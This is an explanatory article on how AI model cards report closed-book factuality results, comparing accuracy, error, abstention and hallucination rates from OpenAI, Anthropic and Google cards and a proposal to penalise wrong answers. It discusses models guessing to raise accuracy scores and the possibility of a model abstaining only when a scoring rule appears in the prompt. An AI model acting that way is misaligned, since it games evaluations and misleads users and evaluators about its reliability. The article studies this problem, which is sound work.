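# How accuracy-only reporting in AI model cards hides wrong answers and abstentions

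## What a factuality score counts and what accuracy leaves out

Developers test how many facts a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) has learned by asking it short questions with one right answer. The questions are closed-book if the model must answer without web search or other tools. The model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". The headline figure is usually accuracy, the share of all questions the model got right. Accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so inventing a date of birth counts the same as replying "I don't know".

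OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Readers who saw only the accuracy figures would put o4-mini slightly ahead, without learning that it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

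The figures first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The two-point lead in accuracy is small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from the same month, reports that o4-mini got 23.4% correct and 75.0% wrong. The gap in errors is much larger, and researchers at Google found it again in their own test. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions. On these, o4-mini got 23.0% correct and 73.5% wrong, while the newer model, listed as GPT 5 Mini, got 17.3% correct and 23.1% wrong.

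### Where model cards came from

A model card is a document in which a developer reports a model's intended uses, test results and limits. OpenAI often calls its own a system card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the idea after commercial face-analysis systems were found to make far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, a problem people discovered only once the systems were in use. The paper proposed a one- to two-page record for every released model, so that buyers, regulators and people affected by the model could see how well it worked and for whom.

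"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers state which performance measures they report and why they chose those over others. If the model uses a decision threshold (the score above which it outputs "yes"), they should give the threshold and the reason for it, and a digital card should ideally have a slider that shows performance at other thresholds. The paper also recommends that developers explain how they estimated uncertainty, for example with a standard deviation or a confidence interval.

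For classifiers, meaning models that sort inputs into categories, Mitchell and colleagues named four error rates:

- the false positive rate, the share of actual "no" cases that the model marks "yes";
- the false negative rate, the share of actual "yes" cases that it marks "no";
- the false discovery rate, the share of its "yes" verdicts that are wrong;
- the false omission rate, the share of its "no" verdicts that are wrong.

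"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends "listing all values" for the four error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritised and why, because different people care about different errors. The operator of a surveillance system may worry most about missing a face, while the people it watches may worry about false matches. The paper's sample card for a smile detector reports all four rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals.

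The list has no entry for abstention because Mitchell and colleagues had classifiers in mind, not systems that can say "I don't know". Even so, a card that reports only accuracy falls well short of what they asked for. They thought cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not, and wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in.

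### How a reply gets its grade

Every rate below depends on a person or program having sorted the replies. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built SimpleQA at OpenAI and describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). In this test, a second language model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and assigns the reply one of three labels. A reply is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it is hedged. It is "not attempted", SimpleQA's term for an abstention, if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

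One example question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. Telling the user to look it up online counts as not attempted, so the category covers more than "I don't know". A model that names one of Barack Obama's daughters and says it is unsure of the other is also graded as not attempted, but a model that names only one and stops there is graded as incorrect.

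Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two, but most replies are easy to grade. To find the hard ones, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times, then read those whose grades varied most. Soft refusals were one cause of the variation. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives an exact number; the reference answer was seven. That reply could be read as a wrong claim about the show or as a way of not answering.

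Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats a reply that offers several possible answers without picking one. The original instructions include such a reply among their examples of incorrect answers, and the revised instructions count it as not attempted. The same reply can therefore count as an error under one version and an abstention under the other, with no change in accuracy.

Some tests add a fourth grade to right, wrong and "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, marks a reply "partially correct" if it is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" where the answer is 24.8. No such scheme is complete, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) concede in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the three basic grades still lump small slips together with serious errors.

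### The rates and their formulas

Let C be the number of correct replies, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions, so that the total number of questions is N = C + W + A. The common rates are all calculated from these counts.

| Rate | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | W / N | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | A / N | 1% | 52% |
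| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 99% | 48% |
| Error rate among answers | W / (C + W) | 76% | 54% |
| Hallucination rate among non-correct replies | W / (W + A) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / N | −51 | −4 |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. The technical literature calls the error rate among those answers selective risk. By that measure gpt-5-thinking-mini does better than o4-mini, but 54% of its answers were still wrong, partly because SimpleQA is hard on purpose. Its question writers checked each question against four replies from OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one reply was wrong, so the 54% doesn't estimate how often the model errs in everyday use.

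"Hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. On SimpleQA, OpenAI uses it for wrong answers divided by all questions, which is the error rate in the table. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all replies that were not fully correct. Depending on the definition, the same replies give a hallucination rate of 26% or 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and 75% or 99% for o4-mini. Elsewhere in the *GPT-5 System Card*, the phrase has a third meaning, the percentage of factual claims in a reply that contain an error.

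The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero. It ranges from −100 to 100. Both models score below zero, with o4-mini far below.

### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Suppose a model does not know an answer, but a guess would be right with probability p. Accuracy gives one point for a correct reply and nothing for any other, so the average gains are:

Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

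Abstain: 0

When only accuracy is scored, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A model that guessed the birthdays of a thousand people, without knowing any of them, would get about three right and 997 wrong, and its accuracy would be roughly a quarter of a percentage point higher than if it had abstained. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that when a test marks replies only right or wrong, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Subtracting points for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice.

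By the same arithmetic, the two OpenAI models look less different than they first appear. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had to answer the 52% of questions it declined, and got only about one in 26 of them right, its accuracy would rise from 22% to 24% and its error rate from 26% to 76%. Those rates nearly match o4-mini's, even though gpt-5-thinking-mini's knowledge would be unchanged.

This is a thought experiment, because nobody published how well gpt-5-thinking-mini would have guessed. The figures also don't establish that o4-mini was guessing deliberately. OpenAI describes the pattern as strategic guessing, but a model that was confident in its false answers would produce the same counts. In either case, developers who choose between two versions of a model by accuracy will tend to pick the one that answers everything.

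### Why one number is never enough

The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so it takes two of them to describe a test run. If a model card reports only 22% accuracy, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 78%, whereas at 95% accuracy it could be at most 5%. Accuracy alone therefore leaves the error rate most uncertain on difficult tests, which developers use to tell strong models apart.

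The first SimpleQA results already showed that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. Wei and colleagues measured 8.6% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and 8.1% for o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, but GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of the questions wrongly and o1-mini 63.4%. A year later, Jackson and colleagues found 39% accuracy for both xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%, or roughly 39% and 49% of all questions.

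The problem persists in newer models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test current in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrong, 22%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11% among its non-correct replies, which imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore made between four and five times as many errors as Gemini 4 Carbon, while its accuracy was about nine points higher. Whether the extra correct answers are worth the extra errors depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

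Reporting the error rate instead would not fix this, because a model that never answers has an error rate of 0%. Counting errors only among the questions a model answers has a similar problem, since a model could answer one question it was sure of, decline the other 4,325, and also score 0%.

The hallucination rate among non-correct replies can mislead when reported alone. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a free model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The next lowest was 12%. On the model's download page, a user asked why it was beating the leading commercial systems and offered to add the result to its documentation as a record for truthfulness. The developers, at the Chinese lab OpenBMB, replied that a small model can get such a figure by refusing often, and that readers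 should look at it together with the answer rate and accuracy.

The net score also makes the same model look better than it is, though less absurdly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports a net score of −1, compared with −70 to −89 for models of similar size, and explains that MiniCPM5-1B declines the vast majority of questions. If the net score and the 1% hallucination rate describe the same run, the model answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. Neither figure is enough to show this alone, and a model that is right half the time and wrong the other half would also have a net score near zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, noting that a model that abstained on everything would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 they tested.

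SimpleQA also reports an F-score, the harmonic mean (an average that leans towards the smaller value) of accuracy and the share of given answers that are correct. It simplifies to 2C / (2C + 2W + A). The F-score is 24% for o4-mini and 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which reverses their order by accuracy. But models with very different error rates can have nearly the same F-score. Haas and colleagues report 28.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Opus was wrong on about 16% of questions and Gemini on about 69%. The F-score also favours guessing whenever the chance of being right is more than half the F-score itself, so a model that scores 30% gains from any guess with a better than 15% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues warn about this incentive too, but they put the threshold at 50%.

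Two numbers are enough to show how often a model was correct, was wrong or abstained only if neither can be calculated from the other. Accuracy and error rate are enough, because the remaining responses are abstentions. Accuracy and coverage also work, as do accuracy and net score. Coverage and abstention rate are not enough, because each is 100% minus the other. A test with a "partially correct" grade has four outcomes and needs a third number.

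Even a complete set of rates describes a model at only one operating point, meaning one combination of coverage and error, and instructions can shift that point. Before each question, Jackson and colleagues tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. With a different instruction, the same model might answer more questions and get more of them wrong.

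## What the labs publish and what a reader can recover from it

Anthropic published all three shares (correct, wrong and abstained) for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. OpenAI published two for GPT-5 in August 2025, which is enough to work out the third. Google published only one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so a reader can't calculate the other two. Other cards fall between these cases, and a reader can recover the split from them with some work.

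### Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes one closed-book factual test, AA-Omniscience. Anthropic graded answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It also reports the net score, which is the correct rate minus the incorrect rate, because "a model can inflate its correct-rate by simply guessing on every question". Sonnet 5 got 46.9% of the questions right and 26.5% wrong, and declined the other 26.6%. Its net score was therefore 0.20, or 20 on the −100 to 100 scale that Jackson and colleagues use.

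The card's text also gives net scores and error rates for several older Claude models, from which a reader can calculate their accuracy and abstention rates. Sonnet 4.6, the model that Sonnet 5 replaced, had a net score of 0.14 and got 35.0% of the questions wrong. Adding the two gives about 49% correct, which leaves about 16% for abstentions.

On accuracy alone, Sonnet 5 looks like a slight step backwards from Sonnet 4.6, at 46.9% compared with 49%. But its error rate also fell, by 8.5 points, while its abstention rate rose by between 10 and 11 points. If Sonnet 4.6 had abstained at random on that many more of the questions it answered, its accuracy would have fallen by about six points instead of two, and its error rate by about four instead of 8.5. Sonnet 5 may be better at abstaining on questions it would get wrong, or it may be able to answer different questions correctly. A reader can't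 tell which from these totals.

Anthropic also warns that problems in Sonnet 5's training may explain part of the result, having flagged the second half of the run as unhealthy. Sonnet 5 is also no longer the newest Sonnet, since Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* on September 28, 2026.

The same calculation works for four other models. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from Anthropic's published figures. Anthropic rounds the net score to a whole point, so most of the starred figures could be off by about half a point.

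| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate | Error rate among answers | Hallucination rate among non-correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73.4%* | 20.9% | 5.7% | 22%* | 79%* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72%* | 21.7% | 7%* | 23%* | 77%* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58%* | 21.2% | 21%* | 27%* | 51%* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51%* | 30.3% | 18%* | 37%* | 62%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49%* | 35.0% | 16%* | 42%* | 69%* |
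| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 36%* | 50%* |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 have almost the same error rate, but Mythos 5 answered about 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.6 have net scores of 0.20 and 0.21, and Anthropic calls the two models comparable. Opus 4.6 had about four percentage points more right answers and about four more wrong ones. A user who loses more from an error than they gain from a correct answer would not find the two comparable.

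### How the model with the fewest errors gets the worst hallucination rate

Mythos 5 has the lowest error rate in the table but the highest hallucination rate among non-correct replies. Sonnet 5 has the lowest hallucination rate, although it gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5.

Per 1,000 questions on this test, Mythos 5 gets 734 right and 209 wrong, and declines 57. Sonnet 5 gets 469 right and 265 wrong, and declines 266. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not correct, including declines. That is 209 of 266, or 79%, for Mythos 5 and 265 of 531, or 50%, for Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 has the higher rate even though it made fewer mistakes, because it had far fewer non-correct replies to divide them by.

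Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. The error rate is the one that matters to someone who is about to ask a question of this kind and can't tell whether the model will get it right. Mythos 5 would give that person a wrong answer about 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 about 27%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. On those, Mythos 5 abstained about one time in five, and Sonnet 5 about one time in two.

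On this test, Mythos 5 got more answers right and fewer wrong than Sonnet 5, so no penalty for wrong answers would put Sonnet 5 ahead. A buyer who ranked the two by hallucination rate would choose Sonnet 5, the worse model on this test.

The hallucination rate doesn't cleanly compare the models' self-knowledge either, because the two models failed on different questions. Mythos 5 could answer many of the questions that Sonnet 5 missed. The questions that Mythos 5 missed were fewer and probably harder, and a model may have more difficulty detecting its own errors on such questions.

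Outside tests of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, showed the same split. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and net score, but 15th for non-hallucination rate. Anthropic prefers the error rate, which it calls "the most direct measure of factual hallucination". The error rate seems the better choice for most readers of a model card, as long as accuracy or the abstention rate is reported with it.

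### Mythos 5.1 abstains less

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, again uses AA-Omniscience and the same three grades. But its text now gives only one number, a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. The split among the grades appears in a bar chart without a table, where abstentions are about 2% of replies. Together, these figures imply that Mythos 5.1 got roughly 77% or 78% of the questions right and 20% or 21% wrong.

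Anthropic does describe the tradeoff in words in the executive summary. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. Anthropic doesn't spell it out, but a reader can infer that wrong answers rose by more than correct ones, because the net score fell. Wrong answers therefore made up more than half of the increase in answers. The difference in net score is within the error bars, so the true proportion could be a little under half, but either way the extra answers added little or nothing to the net score.

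The June card is not a reliable check on this, because the two cards give different scores for the same model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a net score of 0.53 in June and slightly above 0.57 in September. Different questions could explain the gap, since the September card specifies the public part of AA-Omniscience and the June card doesn't name a part. Anthropic's side-by-side comparison shows that errors rose from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but a reader who compared the June error rate for Mythos 5 (20.9%) with the figure worked out above for Mythos 5.1 (about 20.5%) could conclude that they held steady or fell slightly. It is safer to compare models only within one card.

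Anthropic ran its honesty tests on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can reach directly. The public gets Fable 5.1, whose safeguards can block a reply or hand the conversation to an older model. Public users whose questions touch on biology or cybersecurity may therefore see more refusals than the published split suggests, or answers from a model with a different error rate.

Anthropic has also cut the number of factual tests. The card for Mythos Preview, from April 2026, covered three closed-book tests, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of it. On one of them, 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time, which leaves 27.0% wrong. The card also had separate sections for multilingual questions and for questions with false premises. In the June and September cards, AA-Omniscience is the only test in the section on factual hallucinations.

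The April card offers a check on the arithmetic above. It put Mythos Preview's accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 70.8%, close to the roughly 72% recovered from the June card, though rounding doesn't quite explain the gap.

### Honesty scores that can't fill the gap

Both 2026 cards report another test, MASK, right after the factual one. It measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or an instruction pushes it to. A model that gives the same wrong date with and without that pressure passes MASK, so the result can't stand in for an error rate. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had similar error rates on AA-Omniscience (21.7% and 20.9%), but Anthropic reports lying rates of 4.4% and 8.6% for them on MASK.

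Anthropic also uses the word "hallucination" in its automated audit of behaviour, where "input hallucination" means misrepresenting a file, a tool's output or something the user said earlier. A model could improve on that measure without knowing more facts or admitting more often that it doesn't know an answer.

### OpenAI

The *GPT-5 System Card* and the gpt-oss card both give accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA. OpenAI calculates the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, so a reader can subtract both figures from 100% to get the abstention rate. For o4-mini in the gpt-oss card, the abstention rate is 1.6%.

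This only works if the reader knows how OpenAI defines hallucination rate. A reader familiar with Artificial Analysis' leaderboard might take o4-mini's 75% as a share of the replies that weren't correct, and calculate that o4-mini got 57% of all questions wrong and abstained on 19%. It actually got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%.

A reader can sometimes tell from the figures which definition of hallucination rate is in use. If accuracy and the hallucination rate add up to more than 100%, the hallucination rate can't be a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis' figures for GPT-5, 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, add up to 120%. A sum below 100%, such as o4-mini's 24% and 75%, fits either definition, so a card that uses the term needs to print the formula.

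For its newer models, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and GPT-6.2 (November 2026), OpenAI has turned to conversations that users had flagged. These have the advantage of being closer to everyday use than deliberately hard trivia questions.

The error rate on a test like that is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, though. If users flag conversations because a model made a mistake in them, the test is full of topics on which at least one model has already failed. A new model can also do better than the old one simply because the test is built from the old one's mistakes. In a long reply, a model can make fewer false claims by knowing more, hedging or saying less, and an error rate doesn't separate these. To see the tradeoff between avoiding errors and giving information, a reader would also need to know how often the model declined to answer, or how many correct claims it made.

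### Google

The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists scores of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.5% on FACTS, a suite that mixes closed-book questions with tests that use search, images or supplied documents. The card has no column for errors or abstentions.

On SimpleQA Verified, then, Gemini 3 Pro could have answered anywhere from 0% to 27.9% of the questions wrongly. The FACTS figure is harder to interpret because it combines several kinds of task, so the missing 29.5% is not simply the total of wrong answers and abstentions.

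When Gemini 3 Pro failed to give the correct answer on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time. If it behaved the same way on SimpleQA Verified, it got about 25% of those questions wrong, which is near the top of the possible range, and declined about 3%. This is only an estimate, since the two tests use different questions and may have used different instructions.

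Google's model card left out the totals for wrong answers and abstentions. Google could have reported both without running another test, because the SimpleQA Verified grader labels every reply as correct, wrong or not attempted. Haas and colleagues at Google had already published results that showed readers how often Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong.

This behaviour can change a great deal between models. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on Artificial Analysis' test, and a year later Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% on a later version. A card that reported only accuracy would miss nearly all of that change.

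| Developer and model | Date | Closed-book tests | Outcomes given | Can a reader compute the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | SimpleQA | Correct and wrong | Yes, by subtraction |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | August 2025 | SimpleQA | Correct and wrong | Yes, by subtraction |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | SimpleQA Verified; part of FACTS | Correct only | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience | Correct, wrong and uncertain | Nothing is missing |
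| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | AA-Omniscience | All three, plus net score | Nothing is missing; also yes for five older or larger Claude models |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AA-Omniscience, public part | Net score in the text, split in a chart | Only by reading the chart |

### Recovering the split from other pairs of numbers

Model cards and leaderboards report many combinations of metrics, and most pairs are enough to recover the rest. In the formulas below, c is accuracy, w is the error rate, a is the abstention rate, n is the net score, and h is the hallucination rate among non-correct replies. All are fractions, so a net score of 20 becomes 0.20.

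| Published pair | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| c and w | w | 1 − c − w |
| c and a | 1 − c − a | a |
| c and n | c − n | 1 − 2c + n |
| w and n | w | 1 − n − 2w |
| a and n | (1 − a − n) / 2 | a |
| c and h | h(1 − c) | (1 − h)(1 − c) |
| n and h | h(1 − n) / (1 + h) | (1 − h)(1 − n) / (1 + h) |

The formula in the last row gives Gemini 4 Carbon an abstention rate of about 37%, based on its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%. The formulas assume only three outcomes, so some of that 37% may be incomplete answers. On a test with a "partially correct" grade, such as Artificial Analysis', the last column means "abstained or partly right".

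Claude Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy and net score of 46 on the same leaderboard imply that it abstained, or was only partly right, on about 10% of the questions. The formula doubles the accuracy figure, so it also doubles that figure's rounding error. If the two published figures are off by half a point in opposite directions, the true share could be 8.5% or 11.5%. Publishing both figures to one decimal place would make that uncertainty ten times smaller.

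A reader can also recover the error rate from the F-score proposed in the SimpleQA paper. If c is accuracy and F is the F-score, the error rate is 2c / F − 1 − c. This calculation is more sensitive to rounding. For a model with accuracy and an F-score both around 70%, rounding the F-score to a whole percentage point leaves the error rate uncertain by about 1.4 points in either direction.

When a card gives only one number for a model, a remark elsewhere in the text can narrow the range of possible error rates. For Claude Opus 4.7, the text of the Sonnet 5 card gives a net score of 0.35 (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) and no error rate. That score alone is consistent with any error rate from 0% to about 33%. But Anthropic also mentions that Sonnet 5 declined 26.6% of the questions, more than any earlier model in the comparison. Opus 4.7 must therefore have answered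 at least 73.4% of them, so its accuracy was at least 54% and its error rate at least 19%, which rules out more than half of the original range.

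## How benchmarks and leaderboards score wrong answers and abstentions

Most tests in a model card are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that many developers run and score in the same way. If a benchmark scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, a card that repeats its headline score doesn't distinguish them either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech surveyed ten influential benchmarks in a September 2025 preprint and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

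### The survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) chose the ten tests by taking those on two popular leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and adding SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They explain the selection in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revision of the preprint for the journal Nature. In SWE-bench, a model must fix 2,294 problems in real software projects. A model that submits a broken fix gets the same zero as one that admits it couldn't find a fix.

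The one exception was WildBench, in which a second language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The instructions assign a 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to fair replies that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues picked them for their influence in June 2025. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, and some credit abstention. One of them, a social bias test called BBQ, includes many questions whose correct answer is "I don't know." The survey is therefore evidence about headline tests, not benchmarks in general, but labs tend to report headline tests. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported results for three of the ten, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

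### Why they would change the main tests

Kalai and colleagues think another hallucination test would do little. In their OpenAI preprint, they compare hallucination with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with a single test, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers a model's score on almost every test that counts only correct answers, so a model that admits ignorance will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. One extra hallucination score would have to outweigh all of those losses.

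They propose keeping the established benchmarks and adding a scoring rule to each question. The rule tells the model how confident it should be before it answers and how many points a wrong answer costs. At a confidence threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. A threshold of 0% is ordinary accuracy, and the instruction then tells the model to make its best guess. (The preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2. Its own formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the Nature version.)

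Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and, now or in the past, India's JEE and NEET entrance exams. Candidates know the rule before they start, so they can decide when a guess is worthwhile. AI researchers have also penalised errors for years, but mostly without stating the penalty in the prompt.

The Nature version calls a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric" question. It also describes an equivalent rule that gives partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model again scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

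### What happened when models knew the penalty

The main addition in the Nature version is an experiment from February 2026, in which Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. They first asked the questions in the usual way, without a scoring rule. Then they added a consistency check. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. Otherwise, the reply became "I don't know".

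Kalai and colleagues report accuracy and net score for each condition. Readers can use these two figures to calculate the shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers, though rounding could put the wrong and abstained shares off by about a percentage point. Each table cell gives the figure without the check, then the figure with it.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
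| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every correct answer it removed. Someone who saw only the accuracy column would conclude that the check made all four models worse.

Next, the researchers told the models the scoring rule. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, this raised all four models' net scores even without the consistency check. GPT-5 rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 3 points and Opus 4.5 gained 7. Adding the check raised every score further.

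However, the models didn't become cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that an open rubric encourages developers to adopt the check at every penalty, including zero. The result for zero is weaker than it sounds because the researchers tested a different procedure there. Abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers carry no penalty, so they replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in accuracy, one or two points per model, come from that choice and are not evidence about abstention. The original check also improved the net score before anyone told the models about a penalty. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 43 to 52, for example. Penalising errors is therefore enough for the check to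 improve the score. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how often it answers.

Under the usual instructions, Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4 by 12 points, 37% to 49%. When instructed that only correct answers counted, Opus 4.5 reached 46% and Grok 4 stayed at 49%. Most of the apparent knowledge gap came from Opus 4.5 declining questions it could sometimes answer correctly.

The same thing happened with OpenAI's two small models. OpenAI's card doesn't show how well gpt-5-thinking-mini would have guessed, but Kalai and colleagues later ran the test on the model, which they call GPT-5-mini.

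| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no scoring rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by about 6 points and its error rate by 56, or roughly one correct answer for every 11 extra replies. That is well above the one in 26 in the earlier thought experiment. The accuracy gain moved GPT-5-mini from nearly 5 points behind o4-mini to slightly ahead. It had scored lower under ordinary instructions because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

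### Objections to the proposal

People may dislike a chatbot that keeps saying it doesn't know. If developers fear losing users, they have a reason to train models to guess regardless of what benchmarks reward. Kalai and colleagues didn't test how users react, but their results partly address this concern. One instruction cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63% to under 2%, so a developer can build a model that abstains well on a test and still have its product answer at a lower confidence threshold. SimpleQA's questions are also deliberately hard, so abstention rates on it are probably much higher than users would see in everyday conversations. Still, neither point gives a company a commercial reason to choose the cautious setting.

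Working out how confident a model should be can also be expensive. The consistency check requires three calls to the model instead of one, two for answers and one to compare them. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the amount of reasoning the models did. Stating the penalty adds only a sentence to the prompt, but its share of the total improvement varied a lot between models. The sentence raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22, and adding the check raised it to 26. For Gemini 3 Pro, the sentence raised the score from 43 to 46, and adding the check raised it to 55.

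No single penalty suits every wrong answer, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. The OpenAI preprint concedes that matching penalties to real harms is impractical, but argues that grading can still be objective if the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, even if that threshold was chosen at random. It adds that one model may then be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses will each score best under some penalties.

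In the Nature experiment, Gemini 3 Pro came first at penalties of both zero and one. But GPT-5 led Grok 4 by 50 to 49 at zero and trailed it by 18 to 22 at one. Stating the penalty makes the grading fair to the models, but buyers still have to decide which penalty fits their own situation.

A more serious difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a mistake would do. Tests without a stated scoring rule are therefore closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt states a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't. The experiment can't rule this out because it tested existing models and didn't train any on open rubrics. This is a reason for model cards to report results under ordinary instructions as well as under a stated penalty.

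### SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and HalluHard

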